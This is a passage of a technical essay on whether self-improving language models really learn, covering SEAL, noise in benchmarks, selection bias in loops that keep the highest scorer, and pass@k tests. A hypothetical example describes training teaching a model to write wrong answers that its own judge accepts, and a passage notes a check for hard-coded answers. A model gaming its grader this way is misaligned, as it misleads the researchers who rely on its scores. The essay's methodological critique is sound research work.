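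"Self-Adapting Language Models" (SEAL) reports that training with GRPO and PPO was unstable. The method it used instead only imitates notes that earned a reward, so GRPO's clipping can't explain the gain. The reward is also informative, because it depends on questions and answers that people wrote. SEAL therefore needs those answers while the model learns to write notes, but not when it later takes notes on a new passage.

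### The gain, arm by arm

The researchers used the base version of Qwen2.5-7B and passages from SQuAD, a 2016 reading test built on Wikipedia articles. They tested each arm on 974 questions about 200 passages that had played no part in the outer loop:

| What the model trained on | Score |
|---|---|
| Nothing (the untouched model) | 32.7% |
| The passage alone | 33.5% |
| The passage and its own notes, before reinforcement learning | 39.7% |
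| The passage and notes by GPT-4.1, a stronger model | 46.3% |
| The passage and its own notes, after reinforcement learning | 47.0% |

The paper's introduction reports a rise from 33.5% to 47.0%, or 13.5 points. The arm with untrained notes splits it in two:

- adding notes: 39.7 − 33.5 = 6.2 points
- learning to write better notes: 47.0 − 39.7 = 7.3 points

Almost half of the gain needed no reinforcement learning. Training on the passage alone added 0.8 points, so exposure to the text can't be the main cause. The researchers also tuned the training settings, so a badly configured baseline is less of a worry than in many of the mathematics papers.

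Each part of the gain could still have several causes. The notes reword the facts, but they also give the model more text to train on, and the experiment doesn't separate these two effects. It also doesn't test whether the 7.3 points depend on training on the winning notes. That would require fine-tuning the model on randomly chosen notes instead, since a base model might write tidier notes after training on any 50 decent examples.

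Contamination is also possible. Qwen2.5's pre-training data probably included much of Wikipedia, and the model answered a third of the questions correctly before any of this training. Some of the improvement may come from making partly learned facts easier to recall.

GPT-4.1 graded the answers by comparing them with reference answers. This is easier than judging an essay, but a lenient judge could still favour an arm whose answers included more extra detail. The 0.7-point lead over GPT-4.1's notes is about seven questions, and the paper gives no error bars for this comparison.

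### More passages at once

In the main test, a fresh copy of the model learned each passage, so no single copy had to remember all 200. The researchers also trained one model on all the passages together. In the first version of their paper, SEAL beat GPT-4.1's notes in this test too, by 43.8% to 39.4%. *Knowledge is Not Enough* (Tang, Wang and Zhang, 2026) reprints later SEAL figures, which are higher and put GPT-4.1's notes ahead. The later figures come from training all of the model's weights, whereas the first version trained only a small set of added weights.

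| Setting | Gain from adding notes | Further gain from reinforcement learning | GPT-4.1's notes compared with SEAL's |
|---|---|---|---|
| One passage at a time | 6.2 | 7.3 | −0.7 |
| 200 passages, first version | 8.8 | 2.8 | −4.4 |
| 200 passages, later figures | 14.6 | 7.6 | +1.2 |
| 2,067 passages, later figures | 12.2 | 3.0 | +2.8 |

Reinforcement learning helped in every row, but its share of the combined gain ranges from 20% to 54%. Only the first two rows support the claim that a small model can write better study material for itself than GPT-4.1 can.

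### One extra word in the prompt

In one example, Zweiger and colleagues noticed that the notes became much longer during reinforcement learning. They therefore tested whether a different prompt could do the same job, and reported the results in an appendix:

| Prompt for the notes | Before reinforcement learning | After two rounds | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A list of implications (the main experiment) | 39.7% | 47.0% | 7.3 |
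| A long list of implications | 49.3% | 51.8% | 2.5 |
| A very long list of implications | 45.0% | 52.1% | 7.1 |
| Rewrite the passage in a few ways | 49.4% | 55.6% | 6.2 |
| Questions and answers | 37.3% | 48.7% | 11.4 |

Adding the word "long" to the prompt raised the score by 9.6 points, a larger gain than two rounds of reinforcement learning produced with the original prompt. The untrained model's long lists and rewrites also beat GPT-4.1's notes, but that comparison was unfair because GPT-4.1 was given only the original prompt, not the better ones.

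According to the paper, reinforcement learning added roughly 6 to 11 points in all cases, but its figures show a gain of only 2.5 points for the long list. The rewriting prompt is still good evidence for the method, because it was the best prompt before training and reinforcement learning added another 6.2 points. A better prompt can't easily account for that gain, so it is stronger evidence than the headline 13.5 points.

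### A partial replication

In *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation*, Cheong, Cong and colleagues (2026) reran the loop with the newer Qwen3-8B. They trained the copies on the notes without the original passage, so that rereading the passage couldn't contribute to the gain. Over four rounds, the score rose from 20.3% to 27.4% with the implications prompt and fell from 50.3% to 40.7% with the rewriting prompt. The 95% confidence intervals were about three points either way, so both changes are probably real.

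Length may also matter. The rewritten notes got shorter as their scores fell, while the lists of implications got longer. Cheong and colleagues suggest that the loop came to favour short, safe rewrites that left out facts needed to answer the questions.

The fall doesn't refute SEAL, because the replication differed from the original in several ways. It used a reasoning model that had already been through extensive reinforcement learning, but kept training settings chosen for Qwen2.5. It also imitated the two best sets of notes per passage instead of one, and used a different model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to grade the answers. The full subtraction isn't possible either, because the main comparison has no arm for the passage alone or for a stronger model's notes.

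The team also let the model write its own prompts for the notes. The better of two versions showed the model some of the best and worst earlier prompts. Its score peaked at 45.1%, below what the human-written rewriting prompt achieved with no training. The prompts also became nearly identical, with their average similarity rising from 0.81 to 0.98 on a scale where 1 means the same text.

### When the notes become repetitive

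Zweiger told MIT News he hoped the model would learn to write study sheets of the right length and with "the proper diversity of information". In *SPA*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of diversity by generating far more notes, using SEAL's model, 200 passages and 974 questions.

SEAL's test had used five sets of notes per passage and reached 58.2%. With 27 sets the score rose to 70.7%, so writing more notes added 12.5 points, compared with 7.6 from reinforcement learning in the same setting. SEAL did best with very little text, but other methods soon overtook it. At about 120 million tokens, with the same amount of text for each method, the scores were:

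- SEAL: 74.2%
- a single prompt asking for rephrasings, with no reinforcement learning: 86.9%
- a single prompt asking for questions and answers: 89.6%
- seven fixed prompts (the SPA method): 91.3%

Qwen2.5-7B scores 91.4% when it can read the passage while answering, so the last method left almost nothing to gain.

The closest match to SEAL without reinforcement learning is a run that used only SPA's version of the implications prompt. It reached 85.5% with 22 million tokens, 11 points above what SEAL reached with more than five times as much text. The prompts may not match exactly, since SPA's tells the model to stick strictly to the passage. But the gap is large, and it suggests that the reinforcement learning that helped with a few notes did harm with many.

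SEAL's notes had become repetitive. Repetitive text compresses more, and a file compressor shrank these notes about 19-fold, compared with 5-fold for the rephrasings and 4-fold for SPA's notes. The outer loop probably caused the repetition, because it rewarded the best single set of notes for each passage and gave no extra reward when a second set covered what the first one missed.

### Learning the facts or learning to use them

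A model that scores low after training on notes may have absorbed the facts but be poor at retrieving them, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean the notes were bad. Tang, Wang and Zhang tested this by keeping the notes the same and improving how the model answered.

They first fine-tuned a model on one group of passages and notes, then used reinforcement learning to train it to answer questions about them. They recorded how the second stage had changed the weights:

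skill vector = weights after reinforcement learning − weights after fine-tuning

Then they added this vector to models that had trained on other passages. With notes from the untrained model, this raised the score from 39.7% to 56.9%. The 17.2-point gain required no improvement in the notes and was more than twice what SEAL gained by improving them. The gain was smaller with more passages: 8.1 points for 200 and 5.8 for 2,067.

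The comparison includes all of SEAL's arms but lacks an important control, the untouched model with the skill vector added. The vector alone might make the model better at answering questions about facts it already knew, or at phrasing answers in a way the judge accepts. The second possibility is worth checking because GPT-4.1 assigned the rewards used to train the vector.

### Eight puzzles chosen because they were solvable

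SEAL's other experiment used puzzles from ARC, a test of abstract reasoning. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Here the self-edit contained settings instead of notes. The model chose the learning rate, the number of passes through the data, which tokens to train on, and which kinds of extra examples to generate from the puzzle, such as rotated or resized grids.

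The model was Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, which is too small to solve most ARC puzzles. The researchers therefore picked 11 puzzles for training and eight for testing, all of which the model could solve after fine-tuning with good settings. After one round of reinforcement learning, it proposed five self-edits for each test puzzle, 40 in all:

| Method | Success rate | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|
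| Worked examples in the prompt, no fine-tuning | 0% | – |
| Self-edits before reinforcement learning | 20% | 8 of 40 |
| Self-edits after reinforcement learning | 72.5% | 29 of 40 |
| Settings chosen by people | 100% | – |

The 72.5% is the share of SEAL's proposed settings that worked on puzzles where working settings were known to exist. It is easy to misread as the share of ARC puzzles that SEAL can solve. If such settings existed for one ARC puzzle in ten, and the model did equally well on all of those, its success rate on a random puzzle would be about 7%. The 100% in the last row results from the same selection of puzzles.

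Both arms were tested on the same eight puzzles, so the comparison between 20% and 72.5% is still valid despite the selection. The difference of 52.5 points is large, but the 40 attempts are not independent because they cover only eight puzzles.

The model may have learned one good configuration that it could use for every puzzle. The human-chosen settings were the same for all eight puzzles and solved every one, so the model didn't need to adapt its settings to each puzzle. Zweiger and colleagues make the same point when they defend their small training set as large enough for learning a fixed self-edit. An experimental arm that applied the best single configuration from the 11 training puzzles would show whether the model did anything more.

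### Damage to other abilities

A model that keeps rewriting its own weights can lose what it knew before. Zweiger and colleagues updated one model on eight passages in sequence, using a new self-edit for each, and retested it on the earlier passages after every update. Its scores on those passages gradually declined, although it never collapsed completely. They didn't train the model to retain anything, and they retested it only on the earlier passages, so the results don't show whether it lost other knowledge.

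An experiment by Lu and Kankanhalli (2026), in *Agentic-TTT*, suggests that the losses can be severe on the wrong kind of task. They applied SEAL to every question in a mixed test, using the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B:

| Type of question | Direct answer | After SEAL |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about a passage | 4.0% | 46.7% |
| Mathematics | 52.6% | 15.8% |
| Code | 25.0% | 1.4% |
| All eight types | 25.6% | 24.8% |

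The gain on passages and the losses elsewhere nearly cancel out. As with the ARC puzzles, the choice of test questions affects the result. Lu and Kankanhalli mostly chose questions on which some form of training at test time had already helped, so the 42.7-point gain on passages would probably be smaller on an ordinary sample.

### Generators for pre-training text

Zweiger and colleagues suggested extending the idea to train a model that writes new pre-training text for other models. Later projects have built such generators, and some compare them with generators that are only prompted, as was done to split SEAL's gain. *RePro* (2025) trained Qwen3-4B to rephrase web pages, and the trained model produced more useful text than GPT-4o or the same model given only a prompt. In *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026), replacing the trained generator with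 a prompted one cut the main measure of the text's value from 79% to 39%. Reinforcement learning therefore seems to contribute more in these systems than it did in SEAL at large scale. Both systems also reward the generator for staying faithful to the source.

*Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (2026) goes further by altering the reward. Its generator writes short programs as training material. The tests include runs with the reward shuffled or reversed, and one with random programs in place of the generator's output. The original reward gave the best or nearly best results on most datasets. When the reward was reversed, the model trained on the resulting programs did worse than one with random initial weights, which is strong evidence that the reward distinguishes useful programs from harmful ones. The tests used a model with a million parameters, thousands of times smaller than the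 one in SEAL.

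## Chance, small tests and choosing the best run

A score can also rise by luck, especially on a short test or when researchers report the best of several versions of a model.

### How far a score moves by itself

If a model solves a share p of all problems of a certain kind, and a test contains n of them, the typical distance between its score and its true level is the standard error:

standard error = √( p(1 − p) / n )

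- AIME, 30 questions, 40% solved: √(0.4 × 0.6 / 30) ≈ 8.9 points
- MATH-500, 500 questions, 70% solved: √(0.7 × 0.3 / 500) ≈ 2.0 points

On AIME, that standard error is fewer than three questions. If the errors before and after training are independent, the standard error of the gain is √2 times as large, or about 12.6 points. Chance alone could easily produce a 12-point improvement between one run before training and one run after.

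Averaging many answers to each question reduces the luck of individual attempts, but not the luck of which questions are on the test. Suppose a model solves ten AIME questions 90% of the time, ten 30% of the time and ten never, for an average of 40%. With one answer per question, the luck of the attempts contributes 5.8 points of error and the choice of questions contributes 6.8, for a total of 8.9 (the squares of the errors add). With 16 answers per question, the error from attempts falls to 1.4 points, but the error from the choice of questions stays the same, so the total only drops to 7.0.

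Setting the temperature to 0 doesn't remove the noise either. Xu and colleagues ran Qwen3-8B twice on 200 MATH-500 problems with greedy decoding and no training between runs. The second run solved six problems that the first had missed, and missed nine that the first had solved. The main cause was batching, where a server processes several requests at once, which slightly changes the arithmetic. In a further test, sending the requests one at a time cut the number of changed results from 16 to four.

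### Twenty runs of nine models

*A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* measured this noise in 2025 by testing nine small models with 20 random seeds each. It also varied the test setup:

- Random seed: scores moved by up to 15 points on AIME 2024 and 13 on AMC.
- Sampling settings: top-p, which excludes improbable words, moved accuracy by up to 8 points, about half as much as temperature did.
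- Prompt: instruction-tuned models did worse without their chat template.
- Hardware: on five computing clusters, one model's AIME score varied by up to 8 points and another's by up to 6.
- Software: two evaluation programs gave one model the same AIME score and another 22.2% and 17.7%.

The paper calls the 15 points a standard deviation, but it is probably the full range. Even a model with a 50% chance of answering each AIME question correctly would have a standard deviation of only 9.1 points. Some of the other effects may also be due to chance. The software comparison used only three runs per program, so its 4.5-point difference is weak evidence of a real effect. The hardware effect is more convincing. If each cluster's figure averaged ten runs, the study's usual number for AIME, chance would typically spread five such figures over only about four points.

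The researchers then retested published models in one setup, with ten seeds on AIME. These are some of the results for models trained with reinforcement learning:

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-1.5B (starting model) | 28.7% | 22.3% |
| Three Open-RS versions | 28.9–31.3% | 21.3–24.7% |
| FastCuRL | 36.3% | 27.0% |
| DeepScaleR | 37.0% | 30.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B (starting model) | 20.7% | 8.7% |
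| SimpleRL-Zoo | 22.7% | 10.7% |
| LIMR | 30.7% | 7.8% |
| Oat-Zero | 28.0% | 8.8% |

The Open-RS models were originally reported to gain 10 to 15 points on several tests, but almost none of that improvement remained. Of the models trained from R1-Distill-1.5B, only DeepScaleR improved robustly across the tests. The models trained from Qwen2.5-Math-7B kept clear gains on MATH-500, but LIMR's ten-point gain on AIME 2024 was gone a year later. The study attributes this to overfitting, but contamination could also explain it.

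The paper is too harsh in concluding that the gains may not be significant because its plot shows the improved models' average scores overlapping the range of the starting model's individual runs. An average of ten runs is far more precise than a single run. DeepScaleR's 8.3-point lead on AIME 2024 has a standard error of about 2.6 points from random variation between runs, so that variation alone is very unlikely to explain the lead.

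These models are old, but newer models' scores are no more stable on a 30-question test. In *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026), three repeated runs of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model had a standard deviation of 5.1 points on AIME and 1.0 on MATH.

### Training the model again

Testing the same model repeatedly can't show how retraining it would change its score. The training seed affects details such as the order of the data, and its effect can be larger than the test's sampling error. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) repeated one training recipe with different seeds and tested each model on the same 1,000 questions. The variation from training was roughly twice the sampling error.

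Xu and colleagues ran majority-vote self-training with three seeds, and scores on 60 recent AIME problems changed by +3.3, −1.5 and +0.7 points. They sampled 128 answers per problem, so chance in the sampling explains less than a point of each change. The average change is 0.8 points with a standard error of 1.4, which is no evidence of a gain. A paper based on the first seed alone could have reported an improvement of 3.3 points. Training on a stronger model's solutions, by contrast, added 13.0, 14.7 and 15.8 points.

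Other studies report the same problem in their own results. *MedForge-RSI* (2026) tests a system that learns to detect faked medical images. One configuration scored 87.0, the best result in the study, but two more seeds scored 76.5 and 74.5, and its average was no better than that of a control that learned nothing. In *When Correct Solutions Repeat* (2026), a variant of GRPO beat the ordinary version by 1.0 point on AIME pass@1 in the main run but trailed slightly with two other seeds. It led at pass@256 with all three seeds.

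Two or three seeds are enough to expose a fluke but not to establish a small gain. *What Broke & Why* (2026) calculates how many training runs each method needs when scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of about 5 points: 16 for a 5-point gain, 44 for a 3-point gain and about 99 for a 2-point gain. These figures fit the usual standard of an 80% chance of detecting a real gain at the 5% significance level:

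runs per method ≈ 15.7 × (standard deviation / gain)²

The standard deviation has to come from separate training runs. Based on the 4-billion-parameter model's figures, detecting a 2-point gain would take about four runs per method on MATH and just over 100 on AIME. The model's figures come from only three runs, so these estimates are rough, but they suggest that a small gain on AIME is hardly worth reporting.

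### The best of ten

Suppose researchers save ten versions of a model during training and all ten are equally good. Their scores will still differ by chance, and the version with the highest score will be the luckiest one. If the errors in the scores are independent and roughly follow a bell curve, the highest score will on average be 1.54 standard errors above that version's true level.

| Versions tested | Standard errors above the true level | AIME at 40% | MATH-500 at 70% |
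|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 5.0 points | 1.2 points |
| 4 | 1.03 | 9.2 points | 2.1 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 13.8 points | 3.2 points |
| 16 | 1.77 | 15.8 points | 3.6 points |

So picking the best of ten could add about 13.8 points on AIME without any learning. The real gain is lower because versions from the same run tend to get the same questions wrong. If their errors have a correlation of ρ, the gain is multiplied by √(1 − ρ), so a correlation of 0.5 reduces it to 9.8 points. Averaging many answers per question reduces the gain further.

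When the versions do differ in quality, part of the winner's lead over the average version is real. If their true levels have a standard deviation of s and the measurement error is e, the real share is on average s² / (s² + e²). If s is 2 points, only about 5% of the lead is real on AIME, where the error is 8.9 points, and about half is real on MATH-500.

### Loops that keep the highest scorer

Some self-improvement systems repeatedly propose a change, test it, and keep it if the score goes up. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) studied loops in which Qwen models rewrote their own instructions while their weights stayed fixed. In each round, the model wrote four new versions, and the loop kept the best one if it beat the current version on a small set of questions. The researchers also tested the results on 600 questions that the loop never used.

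When the loops used 16 questions for selection, their final scores on those questions were 13 to 20 points above their accuracy on unused questions. With 256 selection questions, the difference was 1 to 5 points. On one task, sorting customers' banking queries, the score on the 16 selection questions rose by 12.5 points while accuracy on unused questions fell slightly.

The same thing happened with GEPA, a published tool for improving prompts. With 16 questions, its validation score rose by 38.8 points on a question-sorting task, but the real gain was 19.2. When Hu and Tang started GEPA from a prompt it had already improved, the validation scores rose by 25 points on each of two tasks, but the real gains were 1.6 and 4.1. These results show how much GEPA's gains could be overstated if someone reported the scores used for selection. They don't discredit GEPA's published results, which come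 from separate tests.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a coding agent that rewrites its own code. The agent is a program that lets a language model edit files and run commands. Over 80 rounds, it changed its tools and working methods, while the model's weights stayed the same. Its score on SWE-bench, a test built from real software problems, rose from 20.0% to 50.0%.

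The paper's task lists show that this gain was measured on the tasks used for selection. Each new agent first tried ten SWE-bench tasks, and those that could still edit code tried 50 more. Agents that solved over 40% of these 60 tasks and ranked in the top two then tried another 140. These scores influenced which agents produced the next versions. A separate model also read the logs of failed tasks and the hidden tests, then proposed changes.

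Luck can't explain a 30-point gain. For a score of 50% on 200 tasks, the standard error is 3.5 points, and the best of 80 equally good agents would on average score only about 9 points above its true level. But the gain could still come from changes that suit those particular tasks. Zhang and colleagues looked through the logs and code and found no sign that the agents had hard-coded answers.

The second benchmark, Polyglot, gives a direct measure of the problem because the researchers tested the final agent on all of it:

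- on the 50 tasks used for selection: 14.0% to 38.0%, a gain of 24.0 points
- on the full benchmark: 14.2% to 30.7%, a gain of 16.5 points

The gain on the full Polyglot benchmark was almost a third smaller than on the 50 tasks used for selection. The full benchmark's 225 tasks include those 50, so the gain on the other 175 was probably closer to 14 points. The abstract gives the full-benchmark score for Polyglot but the score on the selection tasks for SWE-bench.

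Testing each agent on the benchmark it was not developed on gives cleaner evidence. The agent developed on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, against 14.2% for the original agent, which is strong evidence of a real improvement. The agent developed on Polyglot gained 4.5 points on SWE-bench, about what chance could produce on 200 tasks. Moving the Polyglot agent to two other language models added only 1.3 and 1.2 points, although the paper presents this as evidence that the improvements carry over.

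A control run, in which the original agent made all the changes, reached 39.0% on SWE-bench. The full system scored 11 points higher, which is better evidence for self-improvement than its 30-point rise because the control had a similar chance to benefit from selection. But the 11-point gap is only a little over two standard errors, and it seems to rest on one run of each, probably because a full run cost about $22,000. The researchers repeated the Polyglot experiment three times and got an average of 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3. This shows that the process is stable, but each run selected its best agent on its own test tasks, so repetition doesn't remove the selection bias.

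### Keeping luck out of the result

The most direct way to correct for selection is to use a separate test for the final report. Hu and Tang scored the first and latest instructions on 64 questions not used for selection. This removed the average bias and cut the typical error in the reported gain from 15.5 points to 5.7, using about a tenth of the loop's testing budget. Detecting a gain of a few points would still take a few hundred questions. They also tried stricter rules for accepting a change, including a second check on the other half of the selection questions, but these didn't improve the final results over whole runs.

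Retesting the winner on the same tasks helps less than testing it on new ones, because it corrects for lucky attempts but not for a fit to those tasks. *RLDISCOVER* (2026), which describes a system that evolves training algorithms, retested the winning programs with new runs. Seven of nine scored lower than they had during selection, and the paper reports the new scores.

Choosing between versions is not a mistake in itself. *ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026) compared two checkpoints of a small Qwen model trained by the AI agent Claude Code: the last one and the one that had scored best on proxy tests. The one chosen by proxy score did better on average in all five subjects of a separate set of benchmarks. In mathematics, it scored 61.0%, compared with 58.7% for the last checkpoint, though both were below the untrained model's 65.3%.

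Comparing results question by question makes better use of a small test. Suppose a model's score on MATH-500 rises from 70% to 73%. If the two scores came from different sets of questions, the standard error of the difference would be about 2.8 points, so the gain would be weak evidence of improvement. But if both scores came from the same questions, and the model got 25 more right but 10 it had previously answered correctly wrong, the standard error would depend only on those 35 changed answers. It would be 1.2 points, and the gain would be about two and a half times that. If 115 answers had become right and 100 had become wrong, the same gain would again be weak evidence. A paired comparison accounts only for chance in the selection of questions, so researchers still need several training seeds to measure how much results vary between training runs.

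Researchers can also fix the stopping point before they see any test results. *MLToolBench* (2026), a study of agents that develop machine learning systems, trained each method with three seeds and scored every model after exactly 100 updates. The new method beat the comparison method with every seed, by an average of 20.8 points on familiar kinds of task and 5.0 on unfamiliar ones. A fixed endpoint also exposes the late collapses that occur in majority-vote training, which reporting the best checkpoint can hide.

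## Experiments that would show real learning

Repeated runs and a fixed endpoint help rule out luck, but they don't show what caused the gain. To distinguish learning from better formatting or recalled answers, a study needs comparison arms that differ from the new method only in the one ingredient being tested.

### One study from start to finish

A hypothetical team tests a new self-improvement method on a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters. The model writes solutions to practice problems and grades its own work, and the team uses GRPO to train it on those grades. Its score on a public test of 500 mathematics problems rises from 50% to 70%, with the original model as judge.

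Before training, the team should write down its tests, its number of training steps and the comparison that will decide the result. It would then need these arms:

| Arm | What it rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model with its best plain prompt and a few worked examples | A starting score lowered by a bad template or missing boxes | Whether training with a useless reward would have helped as much |
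| Untrained model with the training compute spent on extra answers and a vote | A gain that voting could have provided more cheaply | Whether the trained model also improves with voting |
| The same training with random rewards, and again with format rewards | Gains from the training process itself or from tidier answers | Whether the informative reward taught mathematics or strengthened recall |
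| A less biased algorithm, such as RLOO | A gain that depends on GRPO's clipping | Errors in the reward |
| Two more model families, one with public training data | A quirk of one family (public data can also be searched for test questions) | Whether the result holds for much larger models |
| A test written after the models' training data was collected | Memory of the exact questions | Familiarity with very similar ones |
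| A grader that played no part in training | Mistakes the model learned to exploit in its own judge | Mistakes both graders share |

The team should choose its prompts on practice questions, and the trained model should get the same chance to find a good one. Here is how the headline gain might shrink. Every score in this table is invented:

| Comparison | Comparison model | New method | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
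| Untrained model, default prompt, original judge | 50% | 70% | 20 |
| Best prompt for each model | 61% | 71% | 10 |
| Independent grader | 60% | 68% | 8 |
| Format-reward run instead of the untrained model | 64% | 68% | 4 |
| The same two models on new questions | 42% | 45% | 3 |

A better prompt removes half of the gain. Under the independent grader, the trained model loses three points and the untrained one loses only one, so training had taught the model to write some wrong answers that its judge accepts. The last drop in the gain, from four points to three, could come from memorized public questions, but a harder test can also shrink a gain, so the new questions should be about as hard as the old ones.

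The order of the steps affects how much each cause seems to explain, because a better prompt and format training partly fix the same problem. If the format-reward run scored 65% with the default prompt, comparing with it first would remove 15 points and leave a much smaller gain for the better prompt to explain. The team should report the final lead rather than add up the steps as if they were separate causes.

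Suppose the remaining arms give the following results, which are also invented. With RLOO, training on random rewards leaves the model at its untrained score of 39% on the new questions, while training on its own grades raises the score to 42%, so the three-point lead doesn't depend on clipping. The lead is two points on OLMo and zero on Llama. The team can claim a gain of about three points on one model family and perhaps two on another. If scores vary between training runs by two points, detecting a three-point gain takes about seven runs per arm.

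This experiment takes a lot of compute. Three rewards, two algorithms, three model families and seven seeds make 126 runs, or about 1,000 GPU-days if each run takes a day on eight GPUs, as in Shao and colleagues' experiment. The arms with no training need far less, so it makes sense to run them first. In this example, testing a better prompt alone would have halved the claimed gain.

A fair comparison between training and voting depends on how much the model will be used. Shao and colleagues' setup generates 307,200 answers in 300 steps. If training on an answer takes three times as much computation as writing it, the whole run uses as much computation as writing about 1.2 million answers. Voting over 16 answers requires 15 extra answers per question, so it uses less computation than training until the model has answered about 82,000 questions. A model that people use every day could soon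 pass that number.

### Pass@k as a test of new ability

A three-point lead over the format-reward run would suggest that the model's grades carried useful information. It wouldn't show that the model can solve problems it couldn't solve before. To test that, researchers give both models many attempts at each problem and compare pass@k at a large k.

Training can raise a model's average accuracy while reducing the range of problems it can solve. Suppose a model solves each of two problems 5% of the time. Its pass@1 is 5%, and its pass@256 is almost 100%. After training, it always solves one problem and never solves the other. Both scores are now 50%, so the model is ten times as accurate on a single attempt but can solve only half as many problems.

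Yue and colleagues found this pattern in many models. They compared base versions of Llama-3.1-8B and of Qwen2.5 at 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters against versions trained by reinforcement learning. The trained models led at small k, but the base models overtook them, usually within tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva test, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about nine points at k = 128.

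The researchers also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves with GRPO on 2,000 olympiad-level problems from a collection called Omni-MATH. They tested it on 821 other problems from the collection and on MATH-500:

| Training steps | Omni-MATH, pass@1 | Omni-MATH, pass@256 | MATH-500, pass@1 | MATH-500, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
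| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

By step 450, the model could no longer solve about 43 of the 821 Omni-MATH problems in 256 attempts. After step 150, most of the improvement was on the practice problems, where pass@1 rose by 16 points, compared with three on the test problems.

Results on individual problems are similar. On AIME 2024, a base model solved 23 of the 30 questions at least once, and its trained version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. In a sample of coding problems, the trained model solved one that its starting model had missed but failed four that the starting model had solved.

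The base models had no worked examples in their prompts, which helps explain their low pass@1. This also makes their lead at large k more impressive, because better prompts would probably have increased it.

In the same study, a model trained on solutions from DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, scored well above its base model at every k tested. This shows that pass@k can detect new ability when a teacher supplies it.

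But the results don't show that reinforcement learning always narrows a model's range. After 150 steps, three of the study's six algorithms beat the base model at k = 256 on the Omni-MATH test, and all six did on MATH-500. The differences were small, at most 0.6 points on Omni-MATH, or about five problems.

*The Choice of Divergence* (2025) reports that pass@k fell with the usual KL penalty or with none. A different penalty, which discourages the model from dropping solutions the original model would give, improved both pass@1 and pass@k. Some of the narrowing may therefore come from the training objective, which researchers can change.

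### Lucky guesses and sound reasoning

With enough attempts, a model can get the right answer by accident. Yue and colleagues used up to 1,024 attempts per problem on AIME. A program guessing random whole numbers from 0 to 999 would get the right answer within 1,024 attempts about 64% of the time.

A model given many attempts can reach a correct answer by luck, so "Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?" includes a manual check of solutions. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, the check covered questions that a model answered correctly less than 5% of the time. The base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 such questions, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, after easily guessed questions were removed, the base model had one for five of six questions and the trained model for four of six. On coding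 problems, the base model also overtook the trained one as the number of attempts grew, and a program is very unlikely to pass every test by luck.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, reached a different conclusion by grading the reasoning as well as the answer. Their CoT-Pass@K measure counts a problem as solved only if at least one of K attempts has both a correct answer and correct reasoning. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained by the DAPO algorithm. The base model caught up on ordinary pass@k, as usual, but the trained model stayed clearly ahead on CoT-Pass@K for AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, up to 1,024 attempts.

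The difference was small on MATH-500 and AMC, and there was none on Minerva. The result on AIME 2025 is the most informative because its questions are newer than the base model.

The main weakness is the grader, an 8-billion-parameter model that checked each solution several times. Wen and colleagues got similar results whether they required one, most or all of the checks to pass, and they reviewed some of the hardest cases by hand. But the grader was trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions, so it may be biased towards the long, explicit reasoning that reinforcement learning tends to produce, and repeating the checks with the same model would not remove such a bias.

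Wen and colleagues also explain how a reward for answers can improve reasoning. Suppose 30% of a model's attempts reason correctly. Correct reasoning gives the right answer 90% of the time, and flawed reasoning 20% of the time. The average reward is 0.41 and its standard deviation is 0.49, so the average GRPO advantages are:

- correct reasoning: (0.90 − 0.41) / 0.49 ≈ +1.0
- flawed reasoning: (0.20 − 0.41) / 0.49 ≈ −0.4

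Training therefore makes correct reasoning more common without grading it. This works only if sound reasoning is more likely than flawed reasoning to reach the right answer, and if the model already reasons correctly in some attempts. The argument doesn't explain how a model could acquire reasoning it never produced.

Flawed reasoning can also persist for a long time during training. When Wen and colleagues repeated the DAPO training, the model answered nearly all the easier practice questions correctly after 180 steps, but many of those correct answers still came from faulty solutions.

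### Problems the base model never solved

Yue and colleagues trained their own model for at most 450 steps, and critics argue that new abilities may take longer to appear. ProRL, a 2025 project, trained a model for much longer and reported progress on puzzles where the base model did badly. Wen and colleagues point out that ProRL also reported some losses in pass@k.

More training doesn't always bring new solutions. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 GSM8K problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, using greedy decoding, got wrong before training and right afterwards. The untrained model solved all 29 within 64 sampled attempts. Longer training added a modest gain in reasoning on top of a much larger effect on formatting. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) similarly concludes that RLVR changes how likely each output is, but not how the model represents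 arithmetic errors.

The clearest counterexample uses puzzles that could not have been in the training data. *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) adapts Manufactoria, a 2010 game about building factories that sort robots by their coloured tape, by adding new puzzles and a new programming language for the solutions. Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved every puzzle in one group after training, though it had never produced a working program for any of them in 128 attempts per puzzle beforehand.

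Ordinary GRPO failed because every attempt earned the same reward, zero. Sun and colleagues solved this in two stages:

1. They rewarded each program for the share of test cases it passed. After about 100 steps this stopped helping, with fewer than 1% of programs fully correct.
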